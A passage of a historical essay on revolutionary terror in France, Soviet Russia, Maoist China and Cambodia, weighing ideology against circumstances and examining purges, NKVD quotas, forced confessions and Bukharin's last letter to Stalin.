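A ruler can be innocently wrong if he has made a reasonable effort to find out the truth. Once he punishes people for contradicting him, their agreement is very weak evidence that he is right. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of famine in a province, and that its officials always report "no famine" when there is none. If they are honest and usually well informed, they might wrongly report "no famine" in only 10 per cent of famines, so their report should reduce his estimate to about 9 per cent. If they are so frightened that they report "no famine" in 95 per cent of famines, it should reduce his estimate only to about 49 per cent.

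A ruler who has frightened his officials has no right to rely on their reassurances. He may sincerely believe that all is well, but he is responsible for the fear that keeps them from telling him otherwise.

Stalin and Mao had some reason to distrust bad news, since peasants did hide grain and the officials in Orekhov did deceive their superiors. But a ruler who fears deception needs reports from people who lose nothing by telling the truth, and both men mostly gave their subordinates new reasons to lie. Subordinates could give Stalin bad news more safely if it fit what he already thought. In March 1933 Stanislav Kosior, the Ukrainian party leader, wrote to him about the famine, blamed it mainly on the peasants' poor work, and ended by asking for grain. Ellman thinks Kosior blamed the peasants to make the request acceptable. The letter may have helped to get some food to Ukraine, but it also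 confirmed the belief that was keeping the aid so small.

### Which deaths would better information have prevented?

If Stalin had known in 1929 what collectivisation would do to harvests and livestock, he would probably have chosen another way to get grain. He needed the grain for industry, so he had reason to avoid ruining farming even if he was indifferent to peasants. Much the same is true of Mao in 1958. In that sense, most of the famine deaths in both countries, and so most of the total death toll, depended on false beliefs.

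By the winter of 1932–33, better information would have helped Soviet peasants much less, because Stalin already knew enough to ask for foreign help. He chose not to, partly because asking would have exposed the failure of collectivisation. Ellman estimates that half a million tonnes of imported grain, from purchases and foreign aid, would have prevented 1.5 million deaths, about a quarter of the 5.7 million famine deaths that Davies and Wheatcroft estimate. His figure is crude and assumes that the grain would have reached the right villages. The corresponding deaths in China are those after Lushan. Accurate reports might have prevented many of them, but Mao had made it dangerous to send such reports.

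The people the parties killed or deported for their class are a different case. A kulak could not save himself by proving he had done nothing wrong, since his offence was his class. Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest associates, came close to answering the counterfactual test himself. In 1990 he told an interviewer that anyone who examined the repression of the 1930s case by case would find mistakes, but that it had been necessary to "cleanse the country". He may have been defending his own record, but hindsight had evidently not changed his mind.

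In Cambodia, accurate information could get people killed. Prisoners at Trea Village died because Khmer Rouge cadres correctly identified them as Cham.

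## Did ideology or circumstances produce revolutionary terror?

The Bolsheviks and the Khmer Rouge both took power in countries wrecked by war, and their sympathisers often blamed the war for the killing. According to the circumstance thesis, invasion and civil conflict drove revolutionaries to terror, and other governments under the same pressure might have done much the same. The ideology thesis is that the revolutionaries' doctrine would have led to terror even if nobody had attacked them.

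If circumstances caused the terror, we would expect it to have started after the danger did and grown with it. We would also expect most of the victims to have been people who were helping the enemy or plausibly might have, and the killing to have stopped once the government was safe. If ideology caused the terror, we would expect it to have started early, targeted people for their class or opinions regardless of what they had done, and continued after victory.

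Comparing dates can't fully settle the question, because a doctrine can also create the danger. A government that outlaws all its opponents will soon have armed opponents. Its terror will then closely follow the danger, even though the doctrine led to both.

### France, 1793 to 1794

Historians first had this argument about the French Revolution. France declared war on Austria in April 1792 and became a republic that September. By the summer of 1793 it was fighting most of its neighbours, a largely peasant uprising in the western region of the Vendée, and revolts in several large cities. The elected parliament, the Convention, gave emergency powers to a Committee of Public Safety, whose best-known member was Maximilien Robespierre. Courts sentenced about 16,600 people to death, by the historian Donald Greer's count, and many more died in the Vendée.

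Higonnet (2006), in *Terror, Trauma and the 'Young Marx' Explanation of Jacobin Politics*, credits Alphonse Aulard with the classic version of the circumstance thesis, which he put forward at the end of the nineteenth century and which held that the Terror was a rational response to the military situation. Albert Mathiez, who likened the Bolsheviks to Robespierre's Jacobins, thought the Terror had done more than save the republic, and in 1922 he called it the "red crucible" of the democracy to come (Benigno, 2017, *Never the Same Again*).

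François Furet replied in 1978 that the war could not explain the Terror, because revolutionary ideology had helped to cause the war. In his words, "there was a Revolution that fed on circumstances". He blamed Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that a people has a single general will directed at the common good. Someone who opposed that will could easily look like an enemy of the people instead of a citizen with a different opinion. Walton (2020), in *The French Revolution*, points out that Furet had taken nearly the opposite view in 1965, when he and Denis Richet blamed "accidents" for the failure of the liberal revolution.

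Furet's follower Keith Baker traced the Terror to a decisive choice in September 1789. He argued that in debating the king's veto, the National Assembly chose the language of a single popular will over that of limited government, and so in the long run "was opting for the Terror". Baker later distanced himself from this claim, with good reason. A choice made in 1789 can't explain why the mass executions began in 1793 rather than 1790. Something else must have changed, and the war is the obvious candidate.

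The dates support Aulard's view that circumstances produced the Terror for most of 1793. The Convention set up the Revolutionary Tribunal in March, after defeats abroad, and in September it passed a law for the mass arrest of suspects. Hesse (2001), in *Revolutionary Historiography after the Cold War*, considers such measures harsh but understandable when France was at real risk of losing. More than 70 per cent of the death sentences in Greer's count came from the regions of civil war in the west and south-east, which also supports Aulard.

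Circumstances explain the next phase of the Terror less well. Death sentences peaked in December 1793 and January 1794, when the republic was winning. Its troops destroyed the main Vendéan army on 23 December. General Turreau then sent "infernal columns" through the region, which burned villages and killed men, women and children. Estimates of the dead in the whole Vendée war run from 150,000 to 300,000. Hesse thinks only ideological fervour can explain Turreau's campaign. But armies with no utopian programme have also taken revenge on beaten rebels, and Turreau acted without prior authorisation.

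Hesse also cites the last phase of the Terror in Paris, when the tribunal sent about 1,200 people to the guillotine in five weeks. She argues that repression escalated after the victory at Fleurus had put France out of danger. The dates only partly support her. The Convention passed the law that sped up the trials, by denying defendants a lawyer and leaving death as the only penalty, on 10 June 1794, before the victory on 26 June, although the danger was already much smaller than it had been a year earlier. The executions continued for a month after Fleurus, until the Convention overthrew Robespierre on 27 July. It then quickly dismantled the emergency government, as one would expect if the circumstance thesis were right.

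Timothy Tackett offers a possible explanation for why the killing was out of proportion to the danger. For *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution* (2015), he read letters, diaries and newspapers that members of the revolutionary elite wrote as events unfolded. Their early joy and sense of fraternity gave way to fear of one vast conspiracy, particularly after the king tried to flee in June 1791. Rumours that began in working-class districts spread to the elite, and the war and the Vendée uprising seemed to confirm them. Higonnet reports that Friedrich Engels made a similar guess in 1870, that the Terror consisted mostly of useless cruelties committed by frightened people to reassure themselves.

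Benigno is only partly convinced by Tackett. Some of the plots were real, including the king's own dealings with the enemy. Politicians also used talk of conspiracy deliberately. In May 1792 Jacques-Pierre Brissot, who had called for the war, tried to distract attention from how badly it was going by denouncing a plot. Even so, Tackett's evidence makes it difficult to treat danger and belief as separate causes, because the revolutionaries' beliefs affected how many enemies they imagined beyond the real ones and what they thought those people deserved.

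### Russia, 1917 to 1922

Russia is a harder case for the circumstance thesis, because the Bolsheviks started building a dictatorship before they faced a large war and kept it after they had won.

| Date | Military situation | Bolshevik repression |
|---|---|---|
| December 1917 – January 1918 | Small hostile forces gather in the south | Founding of the Cheka; closing of the Constituent Assembly |
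| May – August 1918 | Czechoslovak troops revolt; the Bolsheviks lose much of the Volga region and Siberia | Return of the official death penalty; orders to take hostages |
| September 1918 | The Red Army begins to recover on the Volga | Decree on Red Terror; mass shootings |
| January 1919 | The Red Army advances into the Cossack lands on the Don | Secret order for mass terror against rich Cossacks, suspended in March after a revolt |
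| January 1920 | The main White (anti-Bolshevik) armies have collapsed | Abolition of the death penalty, until war with Poland in May |
| November 1920 | The last large White army leaves Crimea | Mass shootings of officers and others who stayed behind |
| 1922 | No White army remains in European Russia | Show trial of Socialist Revolutionary leaders |

The Cheka could plausibly be called an emergency measure. When Lenin's government founded it on 20 December 1917, civil servants were on strike and hostile generals were recruiting soldiers. The closing of the Constituent Assembly a month later is much harder to excuse as one. By closing it, the Bolsheviks removed the main peaceful means of opposing them and helped to create one part of the civil war. In June 1918 the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had won the election, set up a rival government on the Volga in the Assembly's name.

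Lenin was also considering terror before the war required it. In an article he drafted around New Year 1918 and left unpublished, he listed methods that different places might try against the rich, rogues and idlers. These ranged from making them clean latrines to shooting one idler in ten on the spot.

Large-scale killing came later. On 30 August 1918 an assassin killed Moisei Uritsky, the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and another attacker badly wounded Lenin. A decree of 5 September ordered that everyone involved in White organisations and plots be shot, and that "class enemies" be isolated in concentration camps. The Cheka shot about 500 hostages in Petrograd. The plotters were a real danger to the government, but the party would have regarded the class enemies as hostile at any time.

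Events after victory also point both ways. The Bolsheviks abolished the death penalty in January 1920, which suggests they had killed out of fear. But the Cheka hurried to shoot prisoners before the decree took effect, and after the Whites left Crimea that November, the Bolsheviks killed thousands of people who could no longer threaten them. In May 1922, with the civil war won, Lenin told the commissar of justice that the courts should not do away with terror but give it a legal basis.

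The Whites were not utopians, and they killed civilians too. In Ukraine in 1919, White soldiers, Ukrainian nationalist troops and other armed bands massacred tens of thousands of Jews. In Finland's civil war of 1918, the Reds killed about 1,500 people outside battle. The victorious Whites executed at least 7,000, and some 12,000 prisoners died in their camps. Much of the White killing in Finland happened as the Reds were collapsing or after they had surrendered, so the killing of beaten enemies is weak evidence that the killers were following a utopian doctrine.

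### How historians of Russia divide

Richard Pipes, in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), rejected the idea that Red and White violence had fed each other. He called the Red Terror an "instrument of governance" and refused to compare it with the White Terror. Cosmonaut's *Historical Narratives of the Red Terror* (2018) treats him as a leading ideological historian, but he put only part of the blame on Marx and thought the Bolsheviks had found their models in Russia's own history of unlimited tsarist rule.

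Martin Malia made the purer ideological argument in *The Soviet Tragedy* (1994), that a party which set out to abolish private property and the market would have to rely on force. His argument fits forced collectivisation, which began eight years after the civil war ended. It fits 1918 less well, since committed Marxists such as Karl Kautsky and Rosa Luxemburg condemned the Bolsheviks' methods at the time.

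Historians who emphasize circumstances stress how much the Bolsheviks changed. Alexander Rabinowitch describes a fairly open and divided party in Petrograd in 1917 that became dictatorial as it struggled with hunger, the German advance and a shortage of reliable members. Uritsky had resisted mass executions, and the worst shootings in the city began only after his murder. Fitzpatrick argues that the civil war was the party's formative experience, in which its members got used to ruling by command and force. Holquist says in *The Russian Revolution as Continuum and Context and Yes,—as Revolution* that Roger Pethybridge, who made a similar argument, never asked why the same war did not produce a similar system in the areas the Whites held.

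Arno Mayer makes the broadest case that circumstances produced the terror. In *The Furies* (2000), a comparison of the French and Russian revolutions, he argues that every revolution provokes a counter-revolution and that the two drive each other to extremes. France could direct much of its violence outwards, in wars of conquest, whereas an isolated Soviet Union turned its violence on its own people. *Violence to Velvet* (2017) likewise stresses that the seizure of power in October 1917 killed few people, and that the counter-revolution started the violence that followed. It puts the civil war's dead at 10.5 million, a total so large that it must include deaths from hunger and disease.

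Hesse objects that Mayer leaves out what the revolutionaries wanted. French leaders regarded the Terror as a temporary means to a constitutional republic, and the Convention had to renew its emergency laws regularly. In the Soviet Union, terror was a way of governing for more than thirty years. Mayer replies that foreign hostility kept the Soviet state in a permanent emergency. But neither an emergency that lasted seventy years nor a doctrine that hardly changed can explain why the killing was so much worse in 1937 than in 1925.

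Holquist rejects the choice between ideology and circumstances. He describes Red and White violence as "twin strands, inextricably intertwined", and traces both to the war and revolution of 1914 to 1921. During the First World War, governments across Europe had learned to treat whole populations as material to manage. The tsar's ministers imposed compulsory grain quotas in 1916, before the Bolsheviks took power, and the Provisional Government declared a state monopoly on grain in 1917. Other countries gave up most such methods when peace came. In Holquist's view, the Bolsheviks were distinctive because they kept using them to build a new society. His account is the most convincing of these because it explains both why the Whites behaved as they did and why the Soviet police state survived the war.

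Arguments about Stalin's rule followed similar lines. In the 1950s many Western scholars used a "totalitarian" model, in which an official ideology and a single party controlled everything and subordinates carried out the leader's orders without question. From the 1970s "revisionist" historians looked for pressures from society and the bureaucracy. J. Arch Getty, for example, described a chaotic system in which Stalin often improvised. Davies and Harris report in *Joseph Stalin* that the archives opened after 1991 support parts of both views. Stalin's decisions were binding in the areas that interested him, but during his holidays in the mid-1930s the Politburo took 89 per cent of its decisions without him. Despite his enormous power, he never felt secure, and Davies and Harris consider this insecurity essential to understanding the terror of 1936 to 1938.

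### Cambodia and the American bombing

American aircraft dropped about half a million tons of bombs on Cambodia between 1969 and August 1973, roughly half of them in the last six months. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that the bombing killed 50,000 to 150,000 people, and he argues that survivors' anger helped turn the Khmer Rouge from a small force into an army that could win. The CIA reported in May 1973 that the Khmer Rouge were using bomb damage as the main theme of their propaganda and successfully recruiting young men with it, which supports his argument.

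Besides the bombing, the Khmer Rouge had help from Prince Norodom Sihanouk, the popular ruler removed in the 1970 coup, who urged Cambodians to join them, and from Vietnamese Communist troops, who did much of their early fighting. David Chandler, Pol Pot's biographer, writes that the bombing broke the Khmer Rouge's encirclement of Phnom Penh in 1973, so it also delayed their victory in the short run.

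Recruitment helps to explain why the Khmer Rouge won, but why they killed so many people afterwards is a separate question. The United States dropped about four times as many bombs on neighbouring Laos as on Cambodia. The Laotian Communists, who also took power in 1975, sent tens of thousands of opponents to harsh camps, but they did not empty the towns or kill on anything like the Cambodian scale.

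Historians disagree about what the Khmer Rouge leaders contributed to the terror. Michael Vickery, in *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984), sees a peasant revolution in which the leaders largely went along with their followers' hatred of the towns. He points out that conditions differed greatly between regions. Kiernan, in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), argues that the central leadership steadily took control and that race mattered more to it than class. Chandler gives more weight to communism and sees Pol Pot's party as taking Soviet and Chinese examples to an extreme.

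Vickery is right that local conditions varied, but peasant anger can't account for secret national plans, the abolition of money or the hunt for people with Vietnamese mothers. Kiernan's emphasis on race explains that hunt well, but it explains less about most of the victims, who were Khmer like their killers. Chandler's approach explains the communes and the class categories better.

The timing of the Khmer Rouge's killings weakens the circumstance thesis. The civil war ended in April 1975, and the Khmer Rouge immediately began killing officers and officials of the defeated government. The worst years were 1977 and 1978, during a border war with Vietnam that their own raids had done much to start. In 1978 they massacred people from eastern Cambodia, whom they accused of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds".

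### Leader Maynard's theory of terror as security policy

Leader Maynard thinks ideology usually leads to mass killing through accusations that present neighbours as enemy soldiers. In his account, which he calls "neo-ideological", a crisis makes mass killing possible, but whether it happens depends on how strong "hardline" ideas about security already are.

Hardliners describe certain civilians as a threat, accuse them of serious crimes and deny that they belong to the community. They present killing these civilians as a tough, soldierly duty, promise that it will bring great benefits, and insist there is no alternative. Several of these ideas appear in Stalin's reply to Sholokhov about the starving grain growers.

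Few of the killers need to be devoted believers. Leader Maynard expects to find some among the leaders, but most of the others have accepted the justifications only partly or only recently. They may also want promotion or fear for themselves. Someone who believes none of it may still join in because his superiors and colleagues all behave as if it were true. Their pressure may be his immediate reason for killing, but they would not press him to kill kulaks in particular if the ideology had not marked kulaks as enemies.

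His evidence comes mainly from four very different cases: Stalin's repression in the 1930s, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the Guatemalan civil war and the Rwandan genocide. In each, he finds that the main justifications were circulating before the killing began. He also argues that danger alone explains too little, because governments facing similar threats choose differently. The Ottoman Empire feared in 1915 that its Armenians would side with Russia and set out to destroy them, while other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not set out to destroy theirs. Mass killing also often hurts the killers. In Guatemala, massacres of Maya villagers drove many survivors to join the guerrillas.

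Leader Maynard concludes that even Stalin's terror was mainly an attempt to secure the Soviet state against supposed threats, not part of a long-standing plan to transform society. *The Great Fear*, which draws on Soviet intelligence files, also attributes the terror to the leaders' grossly exaggerated fears.

Like the circumstance thesis, the theory holds that mass killing usually begins in a crisis and that the killers are trying to protect something. It also holds, like the ideology thesis, that no crisis makes mass killing the obvious response, but it doesn't treat utopian dreams as the main cause.

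Thomas Peak, reviewing Leader Maynard in *International Affairs* in 2023, accepted that security politics can turn murderous without an especially extreme or hateful ideology. But Leader Maynard counts any distinctive political worldview as an ideology, which makes it almost inevitable that ideology will turn out to matter. He answers that researchers can avoid circular reasoning by identifying a group's ideas from something other than the killing itself. He also concedes that his evidence falls short of proof, and none of his full case studies covers a crisis that passed without mass killing. Such a case would be a useful test because it might show hardline ideas that did not lead to mass killing.

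Scholars who stress utopian aims, such as Eric Weitz, have a stronger reply, that a government's aim helps determine whom it sees as a threat. A peasant who sells grain privately is a threat only to a government that intends to abolish private trade. Leader Maynard grants that what a government tries to secure depends on its wider purposes. This is a large concession for the Communist cases, because those governments' purposes led them to treat millions of ordinary people as enemies.

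His theory also covers only deliberate killing, and most of the people who died under Stalin and Mao starved. No army was invading the Soviet Union in 1932 or China in 1959. Both governments had started to remake the countryside in peacetime, and they cited threats to security later, to explain the missing grain. Fear of a future war was one reason for their haste, but famines like these would not have happened without the plan for collective farming.

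## Why did the revolutions kill their own founders and loyal members?

Fear for the state's security partly explains why revolutionaries killed officers, priests and landlords, but it is harder to see why they killed one another. Lenin assessed Stalin and five other leading Bolsheviks in the notes where he advised removing Stalin from his post. By August 1940, Stalin's courts and agents had killed the other five. Mao and Pol Pot also destroyed people who had fought beside them for decades.

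### The Soviet party and Order 00447

In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, told a closed session of the party congress that during the purge the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates of the Central Committee elected in 1934 (*Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'*, 1956). They had also arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the congress that elected the committee. Khrushchev said 80 per cent of those delegates had joined the party before 1921, when members could still be killed for belonging to it.

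In three show trials between August 1936 and March 1938, 54 defendants publicly confessed to plotting with Trotsky, foreign governments, or both. They included Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who had once led the party alongside Stalin, and Nikolai Bukharin, one of its chief theorists. The courts sentenced 47 of them to death.

Most condemned officials had no public trial. The NKVD, as the political police were now called, sent Stalin lists of names with proposed sentences. He and a few colleagues approved 38,679 death sentences this way, including 3,167 on a single day. These figures come from *The Great Terror*, a chapter in Jansen and Petrov's (2002) biography of Nikolai Ezhov, who then ran the NKVD.

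Far more people died in what the NKVD called mass operations. On 30 July 1937 Ezhov signed Order 00447 against former kulaks, priests, former White soldiers, members of other parties and ordinary criminals. In the translated extract *Mass Repressions* (1937), he tells the police to end these groups' subversion "once and for all". Each region received a quota of people to shoot and another of people to imprison, usually for eight to ten years. Panels of three, typically the local police chief, party secretary and prosecutor, decided the sentences. In the Siberian town of Tiumen, an official presented 50 or 60 cases an hour.

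| Order 00447 | First quota, July 1937 | Sentences by November 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 75,950 | 386,798 |
| Camp or prison | 193,000 | 380,599 |
| Total | 268,950 | 767,397 |

In the same period, separate "national operations" against people with supposed links to Poland, Germany and other foreign countries produced about 247,000 death sentences.

Most of the people shot in 1937–38 were not party members. Jansen and Petrov cite figures that put about 117,000 members and candidates among the 1.37 million people repressed in those years, or 8.5 per cent. Even if the police had shot all of them, more than four-fifths of the 682,000 people recorded as executed would have been from outside the party. The figures leave out anyone the party had expelled in 1936 or earlier, so the share of past and present members was somewhat higher.

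Khrushchev's speech dealt mostly with the Communist victims. He had his own reasons to avoid the others, because in July 1937, as head of the Moscow party, he had reported to Stalin that his province had registered 41,305 kulaks and criminals, 8,500 of them for shooting.

### Liu Shaoqi and Peng Dehuai

Liu Shaoqi was China's head of state and Mao's expected successor when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. Mao demoted him that August. Red Guards beat him at public meetings the next year, and in 1968 the party expelled him as a "renegade, traitor and scab". He died in detention in November 1969, after long periods without proper treatment for diabetes and pneumonia. Officials cremated him under a false name.

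Peng Dehuai had been in disgrace since Lushan. Red Guards seized him in December 1966, and interrogators beat him repeatedly over the following years. He died of cancer in 1974, still in custody.

Mao was less deadly to his senior colleagues than Stalin was to his. About two-thirds of the surviving members of the previous Central Committee lost their seats in 1969, but many of them lived. Deng Xiaoping, the most important target after Liu, spent several years in internal exile, working part of the time in a tractor plant, and returned to office in 1973. As in the Soviet Union, most of the dead had held no high position.

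### S-21 and the Eastern Zone

The Khmer Rouge set up Tuol Sleng prison, which they called S-21, to find enemies inside the party. Most of its prisoners came from the movement's own ranks, according to Prospect's *On the trail of Pol Pot's chief executioner* (2002). They included ministers, the wives and children of officials, and some of the prison's own interrogators.

Duch, the commandant of the S-21 prison, had been a mathematics teacher who spent part of his salary helping poorer pupils. His friend Chhay Kim Hour had introduced him to the party in the 1960s. About fifteen years later, Chhay Kim Hour arrived at S-21 in a blindfold, and the staff executed him. "Whoever was arrested had to die," Duch told Prospect's reporter. "It was the rule of our party." On a memo about what to do with nine children in the prison, he wrote that the staff should kill them all.

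The largest purge took place in the Eastern Zone, on the Vietnamese border. Its leader, So Phim, was a veteran revolutionary who sat on the party's Standing Committee. After Vietnamese troops broke through the zone's defences in late 1977, the central leadership suspected its officials of treason, and in May 1978 it sent troops against them. So Phim apparently could not believe that Pol Pot had ordered the attack, and tried to reach him to explain. He killed himself when soldiers closed in. Kiernan estimates that the leadership went on to kill at least 100,000 people from the zone, most of them ordinary villagers. Some of the surviving officials, who might never have changed sides if Pol Pot had not tried to kill them as traitors, fled to Vietnam and came back with its army in January 1979 to form a new government.

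### When the plan cannot be wrong

When a party's programme fails to bring the plenty it promised, the programme may be mistaken, officials may have carried it out badly, or someone may have sabotaged it. Sabotage is the safest explanation to offer, because a member who blames the programme is treated as a heretic and an official who admits to bad work incriminates himself.

Halfin finds this reasoning throughout the records of the Great Purge. In 1937 financial managers said they had once blamed explosions at oil refineries on neglect, but had since learned from confessions that the cause was sabotage. Kliment Voroshilov, the war commissar, said he had mistaken conscious counter-revolution for absent-mindedness. By then the party had announced that it had eliminated the exploiting classes, so it could no longer easily blame them and had to look for saboteurs among people who passed for loyal.

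A good record was then no defence, because even twenty years of service could be treated as concealment. In early 1937 the Central Committee discussed an official named Karpov, who had supposedly been an enemy since 1934. Pavel Postyshev, a senior Ukrainian leader, found it strange that a man could spend the hardest years with the party and then desert it. Molotov suggested that Karpov had probably been an enemy from early on. Postyshev gave way, agreeing that Karpov must have had "a worm living inside him the whole time". The police arrested Postyshev the following year.

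In Halfin's phrase, the Communists "killed the similar, not the different". This describes the purge of the party well, but not the national operations or the killing of Cambodia's Cham. It also can't explain the timing, since the party was as sure of its doctrine in 1935 and 1939 as in 1937. Belief in sabotage made accusations credible, but someone still had to decide how many to act on.

The essayist Gwern, reviewing Frank Dikötter's history of the Cultural Revolution, gives a similar explanation for China. Many people sincerely expected the party's promises to come true. The party had already killed or driven out its open opponents, so when the promises failed, believers concluded that hidden opponents must remain.

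### Colleagues who could take over

Stalin and Mao could not lose an election, so the people best placed to remove them were their own senior colleagues. A respected founder with followers in the army or the provinces was much more dangerous to them than a mediocre flatterer, because even if he was loyal now, he could change his mind. This helps explain why, as Halfin notes, the risk of execution rose with a Communist's rank. Jansen and Petrov think Stalin wanted to replace the Old Bolsheviks with younger officials, trained under his rule, who would carry out any order.

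In Gwern's summary of Dikötter, Khrushchev's speech made Mao fear that the party would one day denounce him as the Soviets had denounced Stalin, and he purged it of people who might. One of the colleagues he purged was Peng Zhen, who ran the capital. Peng's deputy, Wu Han, had written a historical play about an honest official whom the emperor dismissed, and Mao arranged for a critic to attack it as a disguised assault on the party. This trapped Peng, who would be sheltering an enemy if he defended Wu and admitting that he had missed one if he condemned him. Mao removed Peng in the spring of 1966.

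Kings and generals with no plan for improving humanity have killed their rivals too, so the wish to remove rivals has no special connection with idealism. But their doctrine let Stalin and Mao persuade a rival's admirers that he was a traitor.

### Competing to prove loyalty

In July 1937 Ezhov called regional police chiefs to Moscow to discuss the coming arrests. One of them, A. I. Uspenskii, later testified that they "tried to surpass each other" with the numbers they reported. Another, S. N. Mironov, remembered threats against chiefs who were too slow, and colleagues who left in low spirits. Both men said this as prisoners after Ezhov's fall, when it was in their interest to blame him.

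The numbers are better evidence. Omsk province began with a quota of 1,000 people to shoot. By 10 December the quota had risen to 11,000, and the province's police chief was reporting 11,050 death sentences and asking Moscow to approve the extra 50. When police in Western Siberia heard that their province ranked second in the country for destroying enemies, the mood "reached ecstasy", according to one of them.

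An official who asked for fewer arrests might seem to sympathise with the enemy, and the NKVD arrested several regional chiefs that summer. The chief in Belarus, B. D. Berman, complained that Ezhov had sent another quota of old Communists to arrest when there were none left. The police later shot Berman, Mironov, Uspenskii and Ezhov.

Chinese students competed for status. Gwern points out that Red Guards could win it through militancy, and that students from "red" families could use militancy against classmates who did better in their studies. But the official line kept changing, so a diary or slogan that had proved someone's loyalty could incriminate them a month later.

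### How confessions multiplied arrests

Halfin reports that NKVD interrogators lost interest in why a prisoner had supposedly turned traitor and wanted mainly to know whom he knew. Suppose every prisoner names five people under torture, and the police arrest 30 per cent of those named. Each arrest then leads to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more, and after *n* further rounds:

arrests in the round = first arrests × 1.5ⁿ

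If the police first arrest 100 people and each round is 1.5 times as large as the last, they arrest 150 in the second round and 225 in the third. By the eleventh round they are arresting about 5,770 people, and the total has reached about 17,100, even if none of them has done anything wrong.

The result depends heavily on what share of the named people the police arrest. If they arrest 15 per cent instead of 30, each round is only three-quarters the size of the last, and the purge dies out after about 400 arrests. At 20 per cent, each round is the same size as the last. Real purges could not keep growing at a constant rate for long, because prisoners named many of the same people.

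The police also supplied names themselves. Khrushchev told the congress about Rozenblum, a party member since 1906. The Leningrad NKVD tortured him, then offered to spare his life if he testified. An official assured him that he would not need to invent anything. The NKVD would write an outline for each branch of the imaginary conspiracy, and he would have several months to memorise it. Stalin encouraged such torture, and wrote "beat, beat!" beside one man's name.

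Duch said that torture alone did not make prisoners at S-21 talk, so he also falsely promised to release them if they did. One of his prisoners was John Dewhurst, a 25-year-old English teacher whom the Khmer Rouge had captured during a holiday in the Gulf of Thailand. Dewhurst confessed to working for the CIA, and said that his father was also a CIA agent, under cover as a headmaster. Because S-21 filed such confessions as intelligence, it had no way of discovering that a prisoner was innocent.

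### The dispute over 1937 and 1938

Robert Conquest argued in 1968 that Stalin planned the terror to win unlimited personal power, and destroyed everyone who might have stood in his way. J. Arch Getty, whom Siegelbaum calls the "arch-revisionist" in *A Response to Revision without ‘Revisionism’*, replied in the 1980s that there was no master plan, and that the terror grew out of quarrels between the central leadership and regional bosses. Oleg Khlevniuk, who has worked in the Russian state archives for decades, argues that the decisions were made in Moscow. Wood notes in *Lives of Jughashvili*, a review of recent Stalin biographies, that Khlevniuk rejects accounts of a decentralised terror that rose from below. Khlevniuk thinks Stalin feared a "fifth column" of people inside the country who would help an invader when war came.

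Conquest's explanation is strongest for the Central Committee and the old opposition leaders, but weak for returned kulaks and village priests because they had almost no chance of replacing Stalin.

Real pressure from the regions supports Getty's argument. A new constitution had given the vote to priests and former kulaks, and the party planned to hold elections in December 1937 with secret ballots and several candidates. At a Central Committee meeting in June, regional leaders warned that enemies were preparing for the elections. Order 00447 followed within weeks, with a deadline in early December, and in October the party dropped its plan for contested elections. Regional officials also asked for most of the increases in the quotas.

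But Moscow had to approve those increases, and it often encouraged officials to request them. The Politburo formally added 183,750 people to the quotas, and Ezhov approved roughly 300,000 more. Jansen and Petrov infer that he did so on Stalin's instructions, though they had no access to some of Stalin's papers. Moscow also started the mass operations, and it stopped them in November 1938. If disorder in the regions had driven the killing, Moscow should have found it much harder to stop.

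The fear of a fifth column best explains why the police singled out Poles, Germans and people returning from Manchuria, and why the government deported some 172,000 Koreans from the Far East. Decades later, Molotov still maintained that thanks to 1937 "we had no fifth column during the war". The purge of the army is harder to explain this way. Khrushchev complained that Stalin had removed officers down to company level, including almost all those with recent combat experience. A ruler who expected war would normally want to keep such officers, unless he feared them more than the enemy. Khlevniuk's account is the most convincing for most of the victims, but Conquest's fits the leaders better.

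### Bukharin's last letter to Stalin

Bukharin had opposed forced collectivisation in 1928 and lost. The police arrested him in February 1937. On 10 December, while awaiting trial, he wrote Stalin a private letter, translated into French by Nicolas Werth as *Boukharine à Staline* (1937). He gave his word of honour that he was innocent of the crimes he had confessed to, but promised not to retract his confessions in public. He wrote that he had felt obliged to confirm the charges because otherwise the party might think he had not given up his opposition.

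He then tried to work out why an innocent man should die. He saw a "great and bold idea" in a general purge, which he connected with the threat of war and the transition to democracy under the new constitution. He reasoned that the leadership was taking no risks by purging the guilty, the doubtful and the potentially doubtful, so it could hardly leave him out. He also saw that arrests led to more arrests, because people under suspicion inevitably talked about one another. He had been furious with his colleague Karl Radek for smearing him, and had then done the same himself. He wrote that it would be petty to raise the question of his own "miserable person" next to interests of world importance.

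Bukharin was tormented most by not knowing whether Stalin believed the charges. If Stalin knew the truth and was sacrificing him to the plan, Bukharin wrote, a terrible weight would lift from his soul: "If it must be, it must be!" If Stalin really thought him guilty, then his own false confessions were helping to destroy other people, and nothing was justified any longer. Bukharin therefore hoped that Stalin was knowingly killing an innocent man. To him, this would mean that someone who understood the purpose of the killing was still in control of it, though most people would think it made Stalin worse.

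Bukharin never asked whether the purge would work. Killing the "potentially doubtful" could guarantee safety only if the people choosing them were not themselves the danger, and he took that for granted.

Bukharin also searched his past for something to atone for. In 1928 Stalin had told him they were friends because Bukharin was incapable of intrigue, and Bukharin had gone straight from that conversation to see Kamenev, a rival of Stalin's. He called this "the sin of Judas". He asked for morphine instead of a bullet, and for a last meeting with his wife. He offered to campaign against Trotsky in America if Stalin spared him, leaving his wife behind as a hostage for six months.

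The letter is difficult to take as evidence of what he believed, because he was writing to Stalin, who would decide whether he and his family lived. Praising the purge carried no risk and might have helped. Shortly before his arrest, he had made his wife memorise another letter, addressed to a future generation of party leaders, which he did not mean Stalin to see. In it he called the NKVD a "hellish machine" and denied any guilt, but he still looked forward to the victory of communism. His faith in the cause was evidently real. His admiration for the purge may have been partly a plea for mercy, or an attempt to make his death bearable.

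At his trial in March 1938, Bukharin spoke of the interests "which we so criminally betrayed", though he denied several of the worst charges. In *Bukharin's appeals for clemency, March 13 1938*, he praised the "broad socialist democracy" growing under Stalin's constitution and offered to live on as a new man under the name Petrov. The police shot him two days later.

### What protection did shared ideals give?

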